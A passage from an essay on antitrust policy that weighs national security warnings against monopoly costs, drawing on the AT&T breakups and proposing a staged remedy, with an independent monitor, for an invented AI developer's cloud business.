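If *H* were ten times *C*, a probability above 10 per cent would be enough, so officials could reasonably heed a warning that was probably wrong. Because a large enough *H* makes almost any probability sufficient, a company also has a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm. A safeguard that halved *H* would double the probability needed.

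Officials will rarely know these numbers, but estimating them would show what they disagree about. They might agree on the probability of harm, for example, and disagree only about the cost of monopoly.

The government made harmful mistakes both when it kept AT&T intact and when it broke it up. After it let AT&T keep Western Electric in 1956, other makers of telephone equipment remained largely shut out of the Bell System's business. After it broke up AT&T in the 1980s over the Defense Department's objections, the lead time for some military lines rose from 30 days to 160. An official who considers only the second case will be too cautious about breakups.

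Dropping a remedy because of a national security warning produces no evidence about whether the warning was right. A staged remedy would produce some evidence, at a lower risk than an immediate breakup. In the invented example, a court could first require the cloud business to serve the developer and its competitors on equal terms, then separate the management, and order a sale only after a year. If the developer's training slowed by more than an agreed amount, the court could stop before the sale. The developer would have a reason to make the early stages go badly, so the court would need an independent monitor and access to the company's records.
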